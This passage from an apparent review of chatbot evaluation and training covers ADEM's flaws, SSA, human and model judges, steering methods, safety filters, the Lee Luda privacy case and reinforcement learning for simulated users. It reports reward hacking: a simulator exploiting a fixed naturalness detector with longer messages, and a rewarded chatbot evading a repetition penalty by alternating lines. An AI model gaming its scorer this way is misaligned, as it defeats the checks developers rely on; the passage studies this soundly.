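Developers mostly need to score replies from models that the scorer wasn't trained on, and ADEM did much worse at this. Lowe and colleagues retrained it four times, each time leaving out one source of replies and testing on that source alone. The correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.22 and averaged 0.15. Some drop was inevitable, because replies from a single source vary less in quality, which leaves less to predict. Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalises to every source except one retrieval system, which seems generous given such low correlations.

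The human raters tended to score short replies higher, with a correlation of 0.27 between brevity and rating, probably because short replies are often generic and fit almost anything. A scorer that only counted words could have beaten BLEU on this test. Lowe and colleagues rebalanced the training examples so that length no longer predicted the rating, but they still found odd cases. In one, ADEM gave its top score to "king james" as a reply in a conversation about high school flings, though a person had rated it 1. They suspect it scored well because it was short.

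Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, ran ADEM on Twitter conversations whose recorded replies people had rated 4 or higher on average. They then damaged or replaced those replies:

| Reply | ADEM's average score |
|---|---|
| Recorded reply | 2.75 |
| Its words in reverse order | 2.75 |
| Its words jumbled | 2.73 |
| The conversation so far, repeated back | 3.03 |
| "fantastic! how are you?" every time | 3.18 |

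ADEM scored one stock greeting higher than the recorded human reply in 87% of conversations, so a chatbot that said nothing else would usually outscore the people in the transcripts.

ADEM's scores bunch tightly around 2.75, which Sai and colleagues treat as a central flaw. Squared error should produce some bunching, since a scorer that can't distinguish good replies from bad ones minimizes its error by scoring near the average. ADEM's results on replies with their words reversed are harder to excuse. Reversal changed individual scores, which correlated with the originals at only 0.52, but it raised them about as often as it lowered them, so ADEM did not consistently penalize scrambled word order.

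Part of the problem is that, once the conversation and the recorded reply are fixed, ADEM's score is linear in x, the vector of the reply being judged. If two good replies score 4 and 5, any text whose vector lies halfway between theirs must score 4.5, even if it is nonsense. Sai and colleagues showed how high bad replies can score by searching about 470,000 customer service tweets for the reply that ADEM scored highest in each conversation. These replies averaged 3.93 from ADEM and 1.9 from people. A developer who used such a scorer as a training reward would be running a similar search for high-scoring replies.

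### What perplexity can show

Perplexity also depends on the recorded reply, but it measures the probability the model assigns to that reply instead of comparing it with another text. A model can do well on the cinema invitation by giving reasonable probability to both accepting and declining. This makes perplexity a good test of imitation, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reply a chatbot finally sends, which also depends on the decoding rule. Retrieval systems, which don't assign probabilities to words, have no perplexity.

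Adiwardana and colleagues asked whether versions of Meena with lower perplexity also gave better replies. Crowdworkers marked, yes or no, whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to the conversation. A reply that made no sense automatically counted as unspecific. The Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

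The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) includes specificity because a chatbot can score well on sensibleness by giving generic replies. Adiwardana and colleagues demonstrated this with a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of DialoGPT's. They judged none of its replies specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's, so the simple chatbot had an SSA of 35% and DialoGPT had 51%.

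Perplexity predicted SSA very well across the versions of Meena. In free conversation, a straight line relating the two accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA between versions (R² = 0.93). On a fixed set of 1,477 conversation openings, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in sensibleness and 94% of the variation in specificity. The best version had an SSA of 72%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other, who scored 97% for sensibleness and 75% for specificity.

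This is the best evidence that better prediction makes replies less generic, and it fits the idea that weak networks default to common phrases. But the versions differed in features such as size, architecture and training time, which can improve a network in many ways at once. They also all learned from the same data and used the same decoding rule, so the result doesn't show how to compare two chatbots trained on different conversations. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which perplexity did not correlate with human ratings.

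Meena's results also show how much perplexity leaves out. Adding a filter and tuning the decoding rule raised the SSA from 72% to 79%, closing half the gap to human conversation without improving the model's predictions. Beam search on a network with Meena's best perplexity produced the near-identical replies about loving the ocean.

Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that a human-level SSA of 86% might be within reach if perplexity keeps falling, though they say it is unclear whether the trend will continue. However, people are unspecific a quarter of the time, so a chatbot that was always specific could score higher than people while sounding less like them. A chatbot can also score well with claims that have no real basis. Crowdworkers were supposed to mark false statements as not making sense, but they couldn't check a made-up claim about moving to Hawaii, which would otherwise count as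 sensible and specific.

The comparison with rival chatbots deserves more caution than the trend. DialoGPT scored 48% in free conversation, but Google's researchers tested it without the network that reranks its replies, because its developers had not released that network or their decoding program. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot from Microsoft, scored 31%, but its designers aimed for long-term engagement, and only a reduced version was available at the time.

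### People as judges

Vinyals and Le had four human judges compare their subtitle model with CleverBot. The judges saw both chatbots' answers to 200 questions and, for each question, chose the better answer or declared a tie. A result counted if at least three judges agreed. The subtitle model won 97 questions and CleverBot won 60, with 20 ties and 23 disagreements. Excluding ties and disagreements, the subtitle model won 62% of the time, which is unlikely to be luck.

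In one case, the judges disagreed over replies to a question asking for the sum of thirty and forty. The network answered "Sixty?" and CleverBot asked what they should talk about. A judge who cares about relevance would choose the network's reply, but neither reply gives the correct sum. When judges are asked only which answer is better, their choices don't show which criteria they used.

The test also used isolated questions, so judges could detect almost none of the faults that depend on earlier turns. A judge who sees only "i'm a lawyer" cannot know that the same model will call itself a doctor when the question changes. Vinyals and Le acknowledge that measuring conversation quality remains an open problem.

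Smith and colleagues tested five ways of collecting human opinions of chatbots. They compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three similar models: the same model without the 20-token minimum for replies, a model with only 90 million parameters, and an equally large model trained only on Reddit, without the later training on conversations collected for that purpose. The person and the chatbot each took six turns per chat.

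The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the full BlenderBot won when people said which partner or reply they would prefer in a long conversation. In the last two methods, people saw only one model at a time, so Smith and colleagues calculated win rates by comparing randomly drawn ratings.

| Method | No minimum length | Smaller model | Reddit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 74 | 49 | 93 |
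| Choose between two whole chats with people | 77 | 56 | 70 |
| Choose between two chats in which each model talks to itself | 82 | 55 | 66 |
| Rate each reply of one model | 55 | 59 | 64 |
| Rate one model at the end of the chat | 58 | 60 | 71 |

The winner is nearly always the same, but the margin varies a lot. Extra training on purpose-made conversations looks decisive in the first row and only helpful in the others. Smith and colleagues think a nonsensical reply is most obvious to someone who is in the middle of the conversation and sees a better reply next to it.

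Some of that margin comes from the counting method. BlenderBot won 82% of the individual turns after the first, and it won most of those five turns in 93% of conversations. If it had an independent 82% chance of winning each turn, it would win a majority in about 96% of conversations. The smaller model's near-tie at 49% is also imprecise, since each turn-by-turn comparison involved only about 40 conversations on average. The true figure could easily be 40% or 60%.

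The ranking of more than two models can also depend on how people rate them. When people marked single replies as interesting or not, the version without a minimum length came last at 35%, behind the Reddit model at 39%. When they rated interest at the end of the chat, the Reddit model came last at 3.30 out of 5, and the version without a minimum length scored 3.76.

In this experiment, Smith and colleagues expected the full BlenderBot to be the best model, and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better evaluation method. That works if the expectation is right. But in the comparison of lengths, a high win rate might only mean that people are impressed by longer text when they see it beside shorter text. Lowe and colleagues' crowdworkers, who rated each reply for overall quality, leaned towards shorter replies, so people don't seem to have a fixed preference about length that an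 evaluation could measure.

Ratings of one model at a time also varied strongly with the day Smith and colleagues collected them, so the researchers had to test all four models at once to get a fair comparison. A score of 4.2 in one paper and 3.9 in another therefore doesn't show which chatbot was better.

Ratings of later turns also predicted the final judgment of a conversation better than ratings of earlier turns did. Ratings of the first turn could be misleading. The large BlenderBot did badly against the small one on that turn, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

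### Language models as judges

By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using large language models as judges for much of this work. The judge receives instructions and a conversation to score, or two replies to choose between. It doesn't need a recorded reply, so accepting and declining the cinema invitation can both get full marks.

How well automatic judges agree with people depends on the question. Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with people about whether a source supported a claim almost as often as two people agreed with each other. That question has a right answer, which anyone can find by reading the source. Whether a chat reply makes sense is less clear-cut. Adiwardana and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other only 76% of the time on whether a reply made sense, and 66% of the time on whether it was specific.

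Raw agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. The crowdworkers' 76% agreement with one another corresponded to a chance-corrected agreement of 0.42 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). These figures imply that the crowdworkers called roughly 71% of replies sensible. A judge that approved every reply without reading it would agree with a crowdworker about 71% of the time, five points less than another crowdworker would. Anyone reporting that a language model agrees with people should also give the chance-corrected figure.

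An average can be reliable even when single verdicts aren't. When Adiwardana and colleagues repeated the free-conversation test of their best model seven times, the SSA had a standard deviation of only one percentage point. Averaging over more replies reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't remove systematic bias. A judge might favour long replies, the reply it reads first, or text written in its own style. Swapping the order of the replies exposes a preference for the first one, and Smith and colleagues randomised the order for their human judges. A preference for the judge's own style is harder to rule out, especially when a related model wrote the reference answers, as in Yu and colleagues' test.

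Fluency can easily mislead a judge because recent models nearly always write well. The older studies hardly tested for it. Liu and colleagues and Lowe and colleagues both left out a question about fluency because people had written most of the replies being rated. Their materials still suggest a useful check for a modern judge. If it scores relevance and fluency separately, it should mark down a random reply from another conversation only for relevance, and the recorded reply with its words jumbled only for fluency.

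Questions about separate qualities of a reply need to be chosen and worded carefully, even when the judges are human. In Lowe and colleagues' pilot surveys, ratings of how on-topic a reply was largely matched the overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.72. When they asked how specific a reply was, agreement between raters was close to chance, at 0.12. Agreement rose to 0.31 when they asked how common the reply was instead. If people can't agree on what a question means, their answers are a poor standard for checking a language model.

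A judge can pass all these checks on ordinary replies and still fail on replies selected for their high scores. The tweets that ADEM scored highest are one example. Nie and colleagues' contradiction detector is another, since people still found many contradictions in the replies it had selected. Researchers who use one judge to choose replies therefore need a different one, preferably human, to check whether the replies improved.

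## Steering without a reward

A developer who wants a transcript-trained model to ask fewer questions or stop swearing has nothing to adjust. The network's only input is the conversation, and it has learned only to continue conversations plausibly. It treats an instruction typed into the chat as another message to reply to. If it imitated the transcripts perfectly, it would comply with "Please stop asking me questions" as often as the people in them did, and would sometimes reply with another question, such as "Why?"

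Developers can steer a chat model without a reward by adding an input, changing the decoding rule, choosing the training examples or blocking unwanted replies. Speaker vectors and retrieved passages are added inputs, mutual-information scoring changes the decoding rule, and entropy filtering selects the training examples.

### Labels for the training examples

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) steered a small recurrent network trained on 2.5 million pairs of tweets and then on Persona-Chat. One of its methods was conditional training, in which a program labels every reply in the training data, for example by whether it contains a question mark. The network receives the label as an extra input and trains with the ordinary loss. When the chatbot is in use, the developer sets the label.

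See and colleagues controlled how often the network's replies contained questions with a setting from 0 to 10. They arranged the training examples so that no replies at setting 0 contained a question mark, half did at setting 5, and all did at setting 10. The setting stayed the same throughout a conversation, leaving the network to determine which replies contained questions. Questions appeared in 1.4% of its replies at the lowest setting and 97.7% at the highest.

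A little algebra shows how far a label can move a perfect imitator. If z is the label, the unlabelled probability of a reply r is an average over the labels:

p(r | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(r | x, z), with the sum running over all labels z.

No term in the sum can be larger than the total, so

p(r | x, z) ≤ p(r | x) / p(z | x).

Suppose 10% of replies to "Can you make it tonight?" contain a question, and 1% of all replies are "Yes, where shall we meet?" Setting the label to "question" raises the probability of that reply from 1% to 10%. No reply can become more than ten times as likely, and a reply that nobody gives stays at zero. The label also has no effect on whether the "yes" is true.

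The network must also be able to learn what the label means. See and colleagues could not control repetition with a label, because people rarely repeat themselves and the data held too few examples. They also failed with a label for how closely a reply relates to the message. Relatedness depends on both texts, whereas a question mark is visible in the reply alone, and the network learned only a weak connection between the label and the relatedness of its replies.

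Recent speech models use the same approach. In *F-Actor*, Züfle, Klejch and colleagues (2026) describe a full-duplex model whose instructions specify the topic, who speaks first, and exactly how many times the model should interrupt or make a brief acknowledgement such as "mm-hm". A separate vector sets the voice. They trained the model on about 2,000 hours of synthetic conversation with labels for these events, because no comparably large collection of real recordings has them. They started from a small model already tuned to follow instructions, so the labels are only part of the reason it can be steered.

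### Changing the scores during decoding

See and colleagues' other method, weighted decoding, leaves the network alone and changes how the program chooses words. At each step, the program scores every possible next word w as

score(w) = score of the reply so far + log p(w) + Σ a(i) f(i, w),

where f(i, w) measures some property of the word and a(i) is a weight that the developer picks. A large negative weight on word pairs that the chatbot has already used makes it stop repeating itself. A positive weight on rare words makes its replies more specific.

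This method can force a property into the output even if people rarely show it, but the output may stop making sense. The unsteered network responded to a message from someone studying law with "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3 on rare words, the reply also included a question about how long the person had been studying. At a weight of 7, the reply was "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it was a series of fragments in several languages. Conditional training covered a narrower range, but its replies stayed sensible, such as "That sounds like a rewarding career!"

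Controls can also interfere with each other. When See and colleagues combined the highest question setting with the repetition penalty, the share of replies with a question fell from 97.7% to 79.7%. The penalty discouraged word pairs such as "do you" and "what is", which most questions reuse. They raised the rate to 99.5% by letting the search use these pairs and applying the penalty only when ranking the finished replies.

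More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each of 28 versions for six turns and rated them from 1 to 4. These are the scores after a correction for generous and harsh raters:

| Version | Engaging | Seems human |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no control | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Repetition penalty | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Repetition penalty, rarer words | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| Repetition penalty, more questions | 2.99 | 2.35 |
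| Another person | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Penalizing repetition produced about three quarters of the total gain in engagingness. Without the penalty, 47% of the word pairs in the network's replies had already appeared in its earlier replies, compared with 5% for people. The further gains from rarer words and more questions are about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. A version with stricter repetition rules and no other control scored 2.97, which also suggests that the other controls added little. There is better evidence for rarer words in a direct comparison, where people chose the version with rarer words as more interesting 75.5% of the time.

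The most engaging version asked a question in 66% of its replies, more than twice the human rate of 29%. Steering improved the ratings here by making the model less like the people it had learned from. That may not carry over to other tasks, because Persona-Chat tells people to get to know each other. See and colleagues used the ratings to find good steering settings, but didn't use them to change the network's weights.

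### Choosing better examples

A small amount of carefully chosen conversation can steer a chat model, as BlenderBot shows. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first trained it to predict 1.5 billion Reddit comments. They then continued with the same loss on four collections that crowdworkers had written to show particular skills: an extended Persona-Chat, conversations with a sympathetic listener, Wizard of Wikipedia, and a set that blends the other three. The four collections contain about 460,000 utterances, roughly one for every 3,000 Reddit comments.

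Crowdworkers compared conversations with several versions of BlenderBot to published conversations with Google's Meena, and chose the partner they would rather talk to at length. Some versions kept BlenderBot's minimum reply length of 20 tokens.

| Parameters | Crowdworker conversations | Minimum length | Wins against Meena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | No | Yes | 53% |
| 2.7 billion | Yes | No | 50% |
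| 90 million | Yes | Yes | 61% |
| 2.7 billion | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| 9.4 billion | Yes | Yes | 67% |

Removing either the chosen examples or the minimum length brought the 2.7-billion-parameter model down to roughly Meena's level. Shrinking it to a thirtieth of its size lowered its performance less. The examples multiplied the odds of beating Meena by about 2.7, the minimum length by 3 and the extra size by 1.9. These are rough estimates. Roller and colleagues did not report results for the large model with neither the examples nor the minimum length, so the table can't show whether the two reinforce each other.

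Increasing the size again, to 9.4 billion parameters, lowered the average perplexity on the crowdworker conversations from 8.98 to 8.59 but didn't make the chatbot more popular. In a direct comparison, the smaller of the two models won 56% of the time.

The minimum length raised BlenderBot's average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, while Meena averaged 10.4 and people 18.0. Some judges may have preferred BlenderBot's replies simply because they were longer. When Smith and colleagues later had people rate one model at a time, the minimum length gave a much smaller advantage.

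BlenderBot also overused certain phrases. In 100 conversations, it used "do you have" 110 times, compared with 6 in the same number of human utterances. It used "have any hobbies" 34 times, while people never did. Roller and colleagues attribute this to beam search favouring common phrases. They suspect that the model's habit of changing the subject came from the extended Persona-Chat, whose examples were chosen to teach it conversational skills.

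In a similar test against conversations between two people, BlenderBot won 49% of the time. Roller and colleagues don't conclude that it matched people. The conversations began with "Hi!", were short and rarely went into depth, so the model had few chances to contradict itself or get facts wrong.

### A model that plays the user

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b to write the human side of conversations with ChatGPT, using both chosen data and an added input to steer it. They trained an eight-billion-parameter base model on 343,951 conversations, which gave about a million examples. The added input is a short summary of what the user wants, included in each example so that a researcher can direct the model towards a particular task.

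The summary has to be general. In early experiments, researchers couldn't steer a model without a summary, and a model given a fully detailed one just repeated it. A general summary lets the researcher set the goal while leaving the wording to the model. UserLM-8b predicts users' words better with the summary than without it. Models trained without summaries also predicted better when given one, but they improved less.

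UserLM-8b varies its opening messages about as much as people do. On a measure of how few words two openings share, it scored 94.55%, people scored 94.01%, and GPT-4o prompted to play a user scored 74.42%. In a test of whether the models stay in the user's role, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. UserLM-8b stayed in role in 94% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in only 39% and otherwise tried to answer the question itself.

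Naous and colleagues also found that a base model was a better starting point than an assistant. On PRISM, a set of conversations from outside the training data, the model trained from an eight-billion-parameter assistant had a perplexity of 27.25, while the one trained from the base model reached 14.92 even without the summary. They suggest this may be because assistants have learned from a lot of synthetic text that is unlike what users write. GPT-4o's trouble staying in the role is consistent with this, since it still tended to answer questions despite detailed instructions.

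The summary controls the goal of a conversation better than it controls the details. Naous and colleagues gave the simulators 65 programming and maths tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. UserLM-8b added demands that weren't in the task, such as a certain function name or a ban on built-in functions, 43.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o as the user. The assistant's success rate was 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b.

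Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as a more realistic estimate. Real users do phrase things badly and add requirements as they go. But the experiment has no success rate for real users on the same tasks, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Demands invented by the simulated user could also make a task harder than the researchers intended. For example, a correct solution could fail if the simulated user insists on calling a function "rabbit" and the test program looks for another name.

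### Abuse and private messages

Real conversations contain insults, prejudice, names and addresses, and training a model to imitate them does not teach it to leave these out. The problem became public with Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot that the company Scatter Lab gave the persona of a 20-year-old student. More than 750,000 people used it within a month. In January 2021, users complained of its racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, and South Korea's privacy regulator opened an investigation.

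According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, a messaging app. The company had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers or addresses. Its chatbot, Luda, selected each reply from a separate database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, rather than generating new text.

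Retrieval makes the privacy risk direct, because each reply is a copy of something a real person wrote in private. Limiting the database to messages from young women gave Luda a rough persona, but the messages came from many different women writing to friends and partners. The case is weaker evidence about generative models, which don't normally copy whole messages. They can still reproduce private details, since maximum likelihood training raises the probability of everything in the transcripts, including phone numbers. A perfect imitator of these transcripts would sometimes give a real address when asked for one.

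Consent is difficult because a conversation has at least two participants. The messages came from two other Scatter Lab apps, whose terms mentioned "New Service Development". The regulator decided that users could not have expected this to include a chatbot. The Korea Times (2021) points out that Scatter Lab also lacked the consent of the people those users were talking to. The company had also posted 1,431 of the messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without removing 22 first names and 34 locations.

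The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, about $92,900. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that the company had already decided in January 2021 to discard the database and the trained model. Deleting the database alone would have stopped Luda from sending the messages in it, but the trained model had also learned from private conversations. Users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a judgment of 12 June 2025 as under appeal.

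### Filtering the data or the output

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested ways to make BlenderBot less offensive. They measured how often a program flagged the chatbot's replies to Reddit messages and friendly Persona-Chat messages as unsafe. In a harder test, people judged the safety of new replies to 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke chatbots.

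| Model (2.7 billion parameters) | Flagged after Reddit messages | Flagged after friendly messages | Safe when provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit training only | 19.3% | 8.1% | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot | 10.0% | 1.8% | 55.0% |
| BlenderBot, output filter | – | – | 87.2% |
| BlenderBot, filter trained on provoked chats | – | – | 94.4% |

The crowdworker conversations made BlenderBot much politer in ordinary use, but no less likely to reply offensively when provoked. Polite examples change what the model says by default, but it can still produce the offensive replies it learned from Reddit.

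One option is to clean the Reddit data before training. Xu and colleagues tried two filters on smaller models with 400 million parameters. One removed every author with more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30% of the data. The other removed individual exchanges that contained a flagged message, which left 70%. Both made the model safer, but the second worked better despite keeping more than twice as much text. Many people who are usually civil occasionally post something offensive, and the author filter kept those posts.

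However, a model trained only on clean data has no examples of how to answer an insult well. This is a weakness because chatbots often copy words from the message they are answering, and hostile messages are common. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people swore almost 30 times as much at CleverBot as at other people.

They therefore kept the hostile messages but, whenever the filter flagged an example, replaced the reply with an offer to change the subject, such as "How about we talk about Paddleboarding?" After fine-tuning on these examples, the share of the model's replies to Reddit messages that were flagged fell from 10.0% to 0.9%. But the model also changed the subject in 66% of its replies to those messages, even though the same filter flagged only 16.5% of the replies people had given. After friendly messages, it changed the subject just 0.2% of the time.

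An output filter works after training. A second network checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if it flags either, the program changes the subject. Crowdworkers found the filtered chatbots about as engaging as the original. However, the filter only protects against what it can recognise, and anyone who downloads the model can switch it off. Blocking a list of offensive words is much weaker. It lowered the share of replies to Reddit messages that were flagged from 10.0% to only 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another, because people can be offensive using ordinary words.

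### How much can data and prompts do?

On the optimistic view, a developer who wants better replies should supply better examples and a clear description of the task. BlenderBot needed relatively few examples, and See and colleagues' small network matched the engagingness of a competition winner that had trained on about 12 times as much data. A modern base model has trained on so many kinds of writing that it can often use a description without being trained to. Before the model behind UserLM-8b had any training on user messages, giving it a summary of the user's goal cut its perplexity on held-back conversations from 98 to 48.

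The objection to these methods is that they only select among behaviours already in the transcripts. For a perfect imitator with a label, this follows from the inequality. The repetition label failed for lack of examples, and even the version of See and colleagues' network that asked the most engaging number of questions scored a full point below people on how human it seemed.

The objection is too strong if taken literally. A model will answer insults by suggesting paddleboarding once developers write that reply into its training data, even though Reddit users don't respond that way. The inequality describes a model that can only reproduce known frequencies, but networks can also combine things they learned separately, such as a familiar tone and a new topic.

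To select a behaviour, developers need examples of it and a way to recognise them. A program can easily identify questions, length or topic from the text. Truth is much harder to label, as is whether advice solved a problem, because the transcript often doesn't record either. Steering with a label for confidence would produce more confident answers, including wrong ones.

Developers also have to know which examples are missing, and a model's weaknesses may not show up in conversations between people. Xu and colleagues trained their best filter on 5,080 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. These labels didn't change the chatbot's weights, so the chatbot itself still learned without feedback, but the rise from 87.2% to 94.4% came from people judging chatbots' replies.

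## What changes when feedback is added

If replies lose touch with the conversation because nobody scores them, then scoring them should help. A fair test compares one model's replies before and after adding feedback, keeping the starting network, human conversations and decoding rule the same. Comparing an old chatbot with a current assistant isn't a fair test, because the assistant is usually much larger and has trained on far more text.

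### What a reward can change

In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies, a person or program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Let q(r | x) be the starting model's probability of reply r after the text x, R(r) the average reward for that reply, and β the strength of the penalty. The model that best balances reward against penalty gives each reply the probability

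p(r | x) = q(r | x) · exp(R(r)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the perfect imitator that accepts 60% of invitations without access to a calendar now earns one point whenever its answer matches the calendar, "yes" earns 0.6 points on average and "no" earns 0.4. With β = 0.1, the share of "yes" rises from 60% to about 92%, and the answers match the calendar 58% of the time, up from 52%. Without the penalty, the model would always say yes and be right 60% of the time. The reward makes the model's answers more predictable without giving it access to the calendar.

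Feedback can do more if the scorer rewards a better kind of reply. If "I'd have to check" earned 0.7 points, training would favour it over both other answers, provided the starting model sometimes produced it. The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so a reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

### Hand-written rewards

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to reward conversations for going well over several turns. They trained a network on film subtitles in the usual way, then had two simulated speakers talk to each other for up to five turns. A program scored every turn on three things:

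- Ease of answering. The score was higher if the ordinary network thought that a dull reply, such as "I have no idea", was unlikely to come next. The list of dull replies had eight entries.
- New information. The score fell if a turn resembled the same speaker's previous turn.
- Coherence. This was the mutual information between the turn and the conversation before it, which discourages replies that are lively but irrelevant.

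Coherence made up half of the reward, and the other two components made up a quarter each. Under the same beam search, distinct-2, which measures variety in word pairs, rose from 0.015 for the ordinary network to 0.041. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, up from 2.68. But a conversation ended when a speaker produced a dull phrase or repeated itself, and the reward penalised almost exactly these things, so the increase in length is weak evidence that the conversations were better.

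Human judges compared the rewarded network with one that used mutual information only to rerank its replies. The rewarded network won 40% of the comparisons of single replies and lost 36%. In comparisons of whole simulated conversations, it won 72% and lost 12%. The two systems also differed in decoding, since only the other network reranked its replies, but the rewarded network's larger advantage in whole conversations fits the aim of the reward.

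Some replies scored well but made poor conversation. When asked for its full name, the network replied "What's yours?", which is easy to answer but gives no name. Two simulated speakers could also get stuck asking each other's age and name repeatedly. The penalty for repetition compared each turn only with the same speaker's last one, so alternating between two lines avoided it. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards from people would be better. Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT, both from 2022, were trained on people's judgements of model replies.

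### One simulator before and after

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) came much closer to a fair test in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. Their model, UserLM-2.0, plays the human user, as does UserLM-8b, which learned by imitation alone. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to predict users' messages in 167,625 conversations with AI assistants. Then they applied reinforcement learning on tasks from another 10,000 conversations and tested the model from before and after this step with the same sampling settings. The starting network was already an assistant, so even the version without reinforcement learning on these tasks had some earlier tuning.

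The simulator receives a general description of what the user wants. After each simulated conversation, a program calculates

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

- Quality is 1 or 0. It is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's replies.
- Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the messages mention, as counted by a language model. The judge has a more detailed list of goals than the simulator, so the simulator can't score well by paraphrasing its instructions.
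- Naturalness is 1 if a small detector network gives the messages at least an even chance of coming from a real user, and 0 otherwise.
- Termination is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every goal, −0.2 if it ends too early and 0 if it never ends it.

A simulated user that mentions four of five goals, sounds natural and then leaves without ending the conversation properly gets a reward of 0.8 + 1 − 0.2, or 1.6. One that covers all five goals and ends properly, but writes prose that the detector classifies as artificial, gets only 1 + 0 + 0.2, or 1.2. One that copies its instructions gets no reward, however good the rest of its conversation is.

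In early experiments, Gul and colleagues used a detector that stayed the same throughout training. Within 75 steps, the simulator learned to get the maximum naturalness reward by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on real conversations and the simulator's latest output, so that a trick would stop working once it became common. Earlier researchers had tried this kind of adversarial training on chatbots.

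The main test used 2,000 tasks, with four simulated conversations for each. A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended explicitly, covered at least 80% of the goals and scored 0.5 or higher on at least one of three detectors. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Imitation only | With rewards | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the quality check | 75.9 | 89.8 | 87.9 |
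| Goals covered | 76.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Ended the conversation | 62.5 | 82.8 | 100 |
| Score from a detector trained on this simulator | 25.3 | 9.4 | 96.4 |
| Score from a detector trained on all simulators | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.3 |
| Score from Pangram, a general AI-text detector | 50.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Passed at least one detector | 68.2 | 71.8 | 100 |
| Valid conversations | 27.8 | 46.2 | 80.2 |

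Feedback helped the simulator keep to its task. Messages that mentioned none of the user's goals fell from 18.6% to 4.3%, compared with 6.9% for real users. The share of valid conversations rose only from 85% to 91% for tasks with one goal, but from 11% to 37% for tasks with five. With seven goals, only 13% were valid even after feedback, compared with 82% for real users.

The evidence on naturalness is less favourable than the pass rate suggests. For two of the three detectors, the rewarded simulator was easier to tell from real users than the version trained by imitation alone was. The pass rate still rose because a conversation needed to get past only one detector, and scores on the third, Pangram, improved. Gul and colleagues say that the rewards improved task performance without sacrificing naturalness, but the results from the detector trained on this simulator are a reason to doubt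 that.

The best simulator from earlier work produced valid conversations 14.1% of the time, compared with 46.2% for UserLM-2.0. Imitation alone reached 27.8% in the new study, so more than two fifths of the improvement came before any reward was used. The validity test also resembles the reward, although a stronger language model counted the goals during testing.

### A bad reward can be worse than none

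Gul and colleagues then trained other versions, changing only the naturalness reward. One language-model judge rated naturalness from 1 to 5. Another received a real and a simulated conversation and labeled one of them as real.

| Naturalness reward | Passed at least one detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed detector | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Judge rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
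| Judge choosing the real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Detector retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |

Training with either judge produced less natural simulators than training with no naturalness reward. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness depends on patterns across a whole collection of conversations, such as how much users reveal in each message, and that these patterns are hard to explain to a judge with instructions and a few examples. A trained detector can learn them from thousands of conversations.

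The judge in this experiment was also weak. It was a nine-billion-parameter model, and even with the best prompt it identified the real conversation only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stronger judge might have done better, but the fixed detector also failed, so much of the problem lies in training hard against a scorer that doesn't change. ADEM, the network that predicted human ratings, had the same weakness when researchers searched for replies that it scored highly.

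Assistants trained with a lot of feedback can make unconvincing users. When instructed to play a user, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered 79.7% of the goals but passed at least one detector only 10.2% of the time. Its messages were polished and exhaustive. Feedback may be only part of the reason, because the assistant also differs from the trained simulators in size, data and instructions.

The difference matters when developers use a simulated user to train an assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with the same rewards and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to role-play a person, and the other was the same model trained to predict real users' messages.

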